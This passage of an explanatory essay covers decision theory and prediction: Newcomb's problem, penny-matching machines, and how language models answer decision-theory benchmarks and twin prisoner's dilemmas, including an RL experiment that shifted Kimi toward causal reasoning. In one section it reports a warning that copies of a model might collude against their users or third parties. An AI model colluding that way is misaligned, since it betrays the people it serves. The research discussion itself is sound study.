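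Bauer and Gill give two explanations. One is anchoring, in which the first value people encounter pulls their later judgements towards it. A borrower who hears that he is unlikely to repay much may conclude that nobody expects much of him. The other is "moral wiggle room", ambiguity that lets people behave selfishly without feeling guilty. If the investor handed over the money despite a bad forecast, the borrower can tell himself that the investor didn't mind losing it. When the investor went against the forecast, borrowers conformed to it only if it came from an algorithm rather than human experts. Bauer and Gill think borrowers interpret the investor's reasons differently in the two cases.

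A disadvantage of asking each borrower about both forecasts is that borrowers may assume their answers ought to differ. Wiggle room also depends on an investor having seen the forecast, and the recipient in the dictator game had not seen one. Anchoring doesn't require anyone else to have seen the forecast. Bauer and Gill cite earlier research in which consumers shifted their ratings after seeing a prediction of how they would rate something.

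These experiments are too few and too different from one another to show whether conformity or defiance is more common. People seem more likely to conform when a forecast suggests what others expect of them or gives them an excuse, and more likely to defy it when it seems accurate and they lose nothing by defying it. Gorny and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern well, since people sent less but didn't leave the predicted range more often.

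### Machines that play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins money if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so both have a financial reason to be unpredictable. The player who wins when they differ is like Ahmed's traveller, who survives only if Death goes to the wrong city.

Let q be the probability that this player chooses heads, and p the probability that the opponent does. The choices match with probability

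p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If q is one half, this equals one half for every p. A player can therefore avoid losing on average against any opponent, however clever, by tossing a fair coin, but choosing on whim doesn't guarantee this.

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine to play this game against his colleagues. In the abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, he presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which he thought the telephone industry might find useful. Stanton, in *The Aaronson Oracle*, explains how it worked. SEER kept track of three facts:

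- whether it had won the play before last;
- whether it had then repeated its choice or changed it;
- whether it had won the last play.

SEER used three yes-or-no facts to distinguish eight situations, and kept a counter for each that recorded whether repeating its choice had tended to win. The counters stopped at plus and minus three, so a few recent plays could outweigh a long history, and the machine could adapt when an opponent changed habits.

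Hagelbarger's colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version in 1953. According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly predicted whether the player would move a lever left or right, and scored a point if it was right. It looked for patterns in how the player responded to each situation, and predicted that any pattern it had recorded at least twice would continue. Otherwise it guessed at random, based on the position of a part that spun about ten times a second at the moment the player pressed a button.

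When the two inventors connected their machines, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. A software reconstruction in 2020 gave 55.8 to 44.2. Against people, Shannon's machine has a lifetime score of 5,010 to 3,507, or about 59%. That lead is far too large to be luck, but it comes from an exhibit, not a controlled experiment, so we don't know how hard people were trying.

Shannon also calculated that a perfect opponent could beat his machine three times out of four. The opponent would have to track everything in the machine's memory, work out its next prediction and do the opposite. The machine would avoid losing every time only because some of its moves are random. Stanton notes that the method works on paper, but people can't carry it out in their heads while playing.

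### Why people are poor substitutes for a coin

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a modern version that he wrote for a class at Berkeley. People typed "f" or "d" as unpredictably as they could, and his program guessed each key before they pressed it. It was right 70% to 80% of the time. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student, who said he "just used his free will", held it to 50%.

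A program of this kind can be very simple. It can count which key has usually followed each short sequence of recent presses, and then guess that key. Let c be the recent sequence and p(c) the probability that the person presses "f" after it. A program that has learned these probabilities is right with probability

Σ P(c) × max(p(c), 1 − p(c))

For a fair coin, p(c) is one half after every sequence, so no program can be right more than half the time. People are different because they remember what they have just pressed. Aaronson says they switch keys too often, presumably because long runs don't look random to them. But ten tosses of a fair coin include at least three heads or three tails in a row about 83% of the time.

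Suppose that someone who has pressed the same key twice switches 80% of the time, and otherwise behaves just like a coin. The last two presses will be the same about 38.5% of the time, so the program is right with probability

0.385 × 0.8 + 0.615 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62

A program that exploits only this habit can do slightly better than Shannon's machine did against the public. Most people have several such habits, and it's hard to suppress one without starting another.

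People this predictable would lose money in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, in which a customer pays $1 to choose a box that may contain $3. If the seller could predict the choice 70% of the time, the customer would lose 10 cents per purchase on average.

### What this means for the two boxes

Responses to a visible forecast are not evidence of acausal reasoning. In the dictator game, the payoffs don't depend on the forecast, and in the two-box game, causal and evidential decision theory lead to the same choice once the agent has seen the forecast.

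A two-box game with a visible forecast could help identify defiance. After a forecast of one-boxing, defiant players and players who want the most money will both take two boxes. After a forecast of two-boxing, a defiant player will take only the opaque box, which is empty, and give up $1,000 to prove the predictor wrong. A player who takes one box after a forecast of one-boxing is harder to interpret, because she may be conforming or following functional decision theory (FDT).

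Players who can't see the forecast can still guess it and do the opposite, as some one-boxers in Naito and Shirado's study tried to do. Reactance could therefore increase one-boxing even when the forecast is hidden, if players assume the AI expects them to take both boxes. Experimenters could test this by giving the reactance questionnaire to people who play the ordinary two-box game.

People can't defy a forecast that they see only after choosing. Aaronson says that he would doubt his own free will if someone could show him, after he had chosen, a card that had correctly predicted his choice. By then he couldn't protect his belief in free will by choosing differently, as Gorny and colleagues' participants could by sending a different amount from the one predicted.

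The accuracy of the penny-matching machines doesn't carry over directly to Newcomb's problem. The machines learn from a long series of choices by the same person in the same game, but Newcomb's player chooses only once. On the first play, Shannon's machine could only move at random because it had no pattern to use. On the other hand, players of matching pennies try to be unpredictable, while a one-boxer benefits if the predictor can foresee her choice. The 73% accuracy that Tabatabaeian and colleagues achieved from mouse movements is more relevant, because they predicted a single choice between the boxes.

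Like Neal, Aaronson argues that a nearly perfect Newcomb predictor would have to simulate the player, because she could base her choice on anything, even the number of letters in her first teacher's name. When a student objected that limited data would be enough to predict people well most of the time, Aaronson agreed and gave his key-press program as an example. The program contains no copy of the person typing. If a predictor this crude could reach 70% accuracy in the two-box game, for both one-boxers and two-boxers, the simulation argument could not show that CDT and EDT lead to the same choice.

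## Language models and learning agents facing predictors and copies of themselves

It is fairly easy to build a predictor that is almost always right about a language model, though building one for a person would be very hard. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can run it on a question in advance and see what it answers. Copies of a model can also meet, for example when a buyer and a seller both use it to negotiate. The twin prisoner's dilemma then describes a real situation, in which the players' choices are correlated. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that meetings between copies are already common, partly because users tend to pick from a few of the most capable models.

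Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the copies are not quite like Carlsmith's two programs with their whiteboards. Two runs of a model on the same prompt have the same *probability* of cooperating, but one may cooperate while the other defects, like two tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. If one run cooperates, that is some evidence that the model tends to cooperate, and so that the other run will too. But if the model is already known to cooperate 75% of the time, one run's choice gives no further evidence about the other's. Similarly, when Neal's player already knows how her group behaves, her own choice gives her no further evidence about the others.

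Many rationalists hope that AI agents will not follow CDT, because CDT agents would defect against their own copies and could lose money to sellers like the one in the Adversarial Offer. But cooperation between copies also has dangers, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or third parties.

### What models know and what they favour

The main test of how models reason about these problems is DTBench, created by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a right answer; for example, a model might have to work out what causal decision theory would recommend in an unfamiliar case. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 questions are about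 attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no objectively correct answer.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 98% of the 407 questions that involve faithful predictions of a model's behaviour, or dealings with copies and near copies. If a model scores this well and still favours taking one box, the reason is probably not that it has misunderstood the causal argument.

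The benchmark goes back to a December 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. They found that models that understood decision theory better were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general tests. The pattern was clearer by 2026, when the correlation between a model's score on the capability questions and its preference for EDT over CDT was 0.80 across all the models tested, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Anthropic now runs its own decision theory evaluation, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists among the alignment tests.

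More capable models agree with EDT more often, and not only because they are better at working out what it recommends. The benchmark study compared each model's attitude to a scenario with its understanding of the same scenario, and general capability still predicted agreement with EDT.

But the correlation doesn't show that better reasoners discover that EDT is right. Among Anthropic's flagship models, preference for EDT is just as closely correlated with release date (again 0.97), so anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next, such as the training data, could explain the growing preference.

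The score also doesn't distinguish EDT from the rationalists' own theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, quotes a suspicion that the score reflects some other pattern of choices, which a test designed to separate EDT from CDT can't measure properly. Yudkowsky suggested looking for answers that fit FDT, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem but smoking in the smoking lesion. The benchmark's makers replied that EDT and FDT agree on nearly all their questions, so the trend is equally compatible with a growing preference for FDT.

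One of them then reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, setting aside 16 that also measure something else. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17, so the model was departing from FDT too. EDT disagrees with both FDT and an updateless version of EDT on only two. The model's departures from EDT are therefore poor evidence that it follows FDT. When researchers asked models outright which theory they preferred, though, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

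### Asking chatbots about the boxes

In June 2025, a LessWrong user put the two-box game to popular chatbots, and every model he tried took one box. In early 2026, another tester asked four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) for their "personal" answers, and all seven took one box. Both tests were quick and had few repetitions, and the second tester suspected that the word "personal" had influenced the replies.

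The second tester also asked whether the models would change their answers if the opaque box might hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer this time.

Grok and DeepSeek both worked out the averages for a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

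V(both boxes) = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010

DeepSeek concluded that it should take both boxes, but Grok still took one. The tester considered Grok's answer more principled, but EDT and FDT favour one box here only if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate, and CDT never does. At 99% accuracy, Grok's choice goes against all three theories. Grok seems to have followed a rule that one-boxing is correct, without the reasoning that normally supports it.

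The same tester asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen again declined to answer, and all the other models chose to smoke, although Kimi was not very confident. Neither CDT nor the simplest version of EDT accounts for both one-boxing and smoking, since CDT recommends taking both boxes and simple EDT recommends not smoking. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but so does EDT with the tickle defence, on which an agent who notices the urge to smoke learns nothing more about whether they have the lesion by smoking. Parfit's hitchhiker would better distinguish FDT from EDT, because once the traveller is safely in the city, FDT recommends paying the driver and EDT doesn't.

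### Whether models are repeating LessWrong

A model might give these answers because it learned them from LessWrong, where most people favour one-boxing. Readers of the 2025 test noticed that some replies called the predictor "Omega" and framed the choice as CDT against EDT, as people on the forum do. The preference for FDT also suggests this, because few people outside the community hold that theory. Most decision theorists take both boxes, so models that followed them would do the same.

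Most of DTBench's questions are original, so a model can't answer them by reciting a discussion it has seen. It could still have picked up a general outlook from LessWrong and applied it to new cases. More capable models may be better at this, which would help explain the trend. Some readers suggested that other companies train their models on Claude's output, which would spread any preference Claude acquired from LessWrong. The correlation between capability and preference for EDT is still 0.78 without Anthropic's models, but if these readers are right, the remaining models aren't independent of Claude.

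Models' answers may also depend on which authority the question suggests. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when the tester used his standard wording, but took one when he told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Greene and colleagues found that small changes in wording had a large effect on people, too. The agreement among the seven chatbots is therefore weak evidence that one-boxing is rational. They also learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not independent.

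Nothing was at stake in any of these tests. A model that recommends one-boxing in conversation may act differently in a game where it is trying to win points.

### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. At first, the researchers gave the score without explaining where it came from.

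When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation then fell to nothing as the score rose further.
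- GPT-4o chose more or less at random and became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose.

Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose that two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 points while the cooperator loses 1. Let s be the similarity score. Then cooperating is worth

s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1) = 2s − 1

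The value of defecting depends on what the other player does when it doesn't match the model's choice. Most often the models assumed that it would then defect. On that assumption defecting is worth nothing, and cooperating is better if s is above one half. A few models assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did, which makes defecting worth 2 × (1 − s), and cooperating better only if s is above three quarters. This second calculation is the ordinary evidential one, with s in place of the predictor's accuracy. The scores at which the six models began to cooperate fully are roughly what a mixture of the two calculations would produce.

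The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. They nearly always aimed to maximise their own points and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, more of them argued that similar reasoners would reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal theorist, treating the other player as someone it couldn't influence, even when the score was 100%.

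Other results fit evidential reasoning less well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues also told the models that the score came from comparing answers on a particular test. The tests covered moral dilemmas, personality, expert knowledge and Newcomb-like problems, and two consisted of random coin tosses and die rolls. The choice of test made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated matching coin tosses or die rolls as irrelevant to how someone will play, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

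Matching coin tosses are not evidence about the other player's choice, so EDT gives no reason to cooperate because of them. Kundu and colleagues compare cooperating for this reason to superstition, and cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Like the human one-boxers in Naito and Shirado's experiments, the models may be responding partly to a suggestive description, not just to the evidence it contains.

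The models were also bad at judging how similar another model was to them. When they read another model's answers and explanations, they nearly always rated it as very similar to themselves, even on a difficult knowledge test where the two had often given different answers. This is a problem for acausal cooperation because a model that overestimates how closely another player's choice matches its own will cooperate with players who are going to defect.

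### Training a model against its own copies

These experiments did not change the models. In August 2026, researchers published an experiment in which they trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on twin prisoner's dilemmas and then asked it about decision theory. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade.

They wrote 32 short games, each against another copy of the model with the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a one-day fair each choose whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Many of the games used the payoffs above, with 1 point each for mutual cooperation.

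For each game, the researchers ran the model 16 times and scored each run by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced runs that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

1. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and four defectors. It scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47.
2. A defector faces 12 cooperators and three other defectors. It scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6.
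3. The average for the whole group is (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.6) / 16 = 0.75.
4. Cooperators are 0.28 below the average and defectors are 0.85 above it, so training makes the model defect more often.

With these payoffs, the group's average score equals the share of runs that cooperate, so it falls from 0.75 towards zero as defection spreads. But a defector always scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator in the same group, so training keeps favouring defection until every run defects and earns nothing.

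The grading compares choices in the same way as CDT. Each run's grade depends on how well it did against choices the other runs had already made. The grade does not reflect that a model more inclined to cooperate would also have had more cooperative opponents. If the researchers had graded every run by its group's average, groups with more cooperators would have received higher grades, and training would have favoured cooperation.

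Samples of Kimi's reasoning in the game about the fair show the change. At the start of training, Kimi concluded that slashing prices was the dominant choice, but then reasoned that it was in effect choosing for both vendors and held its price. After 70 rounds of training, it still recognized that the other vendor was a copy, but it reasoned that it couldn't influence a simultaneous choice and slashed its price.

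More surprisingly, the training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. Across 1,000 answers, it named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. On net, it gave up about a third of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

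Kimi's new opinions were not very consistent. When researchers asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it said yes in 0 of 20 trials before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it never said yes, before or after training. Mentioning the forum was apparently enough to bring back the argument for cooperating.

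One reader, who generally prefers FDT, thought that it should probably recommend defecting in these games. There is something to this, because in at least 12 of the 32 games, a lone defector won 10 points instead of 2. If each copy cooperates with probability q, the average in those games is

q² × 1 − q × (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − q) × 10 = 9q − 8q²

Copies that always cooperate get 1 point each, but copies that each toss a fair coin average 2.5. An evidential reasoner who could choose its odds of defecting would therefore defect fairly often in these games, but not every time, because then both copies would get nothing.

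The experiment shows that rewarding a model for its actions can change its answers, even to abstract questions. It doesn't show that Kimi now follows CDT whenever it acts, because the researchers measured its stated opinions outside the training games. Likewise, a model that answers "FDT" 100 times out of 100 might still learn to defect if its training graded it the same way.

The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and they doubt that any company would train a model on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction. The pressure would probably be weaker and less consistent, but there might be far more training of this kind. Nobody has measured the effect in realistic training. A company that noticed the effect might be able to reverse it with further training.

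### Learners in Newcomb's problem

Much simpler learning programs run into the same difficulty. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a new kind of agent on a small version of the two-box game, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a policy, which is the probability p of taking one box, and its act is then drawn at random using that probability. The predictor reads the policy but doesn't see the draw. If its accuracy is R, then

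P(box full) = p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)

and the agent's average winnings are

10 × P(box full) + (1 − p)

Increasing p raises this average if 10 × (2R − 1) is more than 1, or equivalently if R is above 0.55, the usual threshold when the opaque prize is ten times the visible one. At R = 0.9, an agent that always takes one box averages $9, and one that always takes both averages $2.

Many reinforcement learners don't compare policies in this way. They try each act, keep track of how much it has earned, and gradually settle on the act with the higher average. At R = 0.9, such a learner would find the following:

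| What the learner usually does | Average for taking one box | Average for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $9 | $10 |
| Takes both boxes | $1 | $2 |

Whatever the learner's current habit, taking both boxes earns $1 more, because the forecast depends on the habit, not the particular act. A learner that starts out taking one box will therefore drift towards taking both, and its average payoff will fall from $9 to $2. As Aryal and colleagues explain, James Bell and co-authors proved a general result of this kind in 2021. In such games, learners that estimate the value of each act can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that still looks best to an agent already following it. They may therefore never settle on the best policy.

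Kimi's training had the same effect. In both cases the reward depends partly on the agent's general tendency, but the learner compares acts that came from the same tendency, so that part of the reward cancels out. If the predictor instead forecast each individual choice and was right about 90% of the time, taking one box would average $9 and taking both would average $2, so the learner would learn to take one.

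Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids the trap and takes one box whenever R is above 0.55. Its design comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed largely by rationalists for agents that can't fully model their world because it is too complicated. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. If one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent plays the second because its lowest possible probability is 0.4 rather than 0.3. Oesterheld and Conitzer's cautious buyer follows a similar rule, but he treats the forecast as independent of his choice and so still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

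The agent's caution does not explain its choice in the two-box experiment. Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It took one box because it compared whole policies and accounted for how the forecast depends on them.

They also say that an agent following CDT would take both boxes here, but that depends on when the agent decides. In their program, the agent picks a policy and the environment then uses that policy to make the forecast. The policy therefore helps cause the forecast, as early precommitment does, so CDT would also recommend a policy of taking one box. CDT would recommend taking both only if the agent could reconsider after the predictor had read its policy, which isn't possible in their program.
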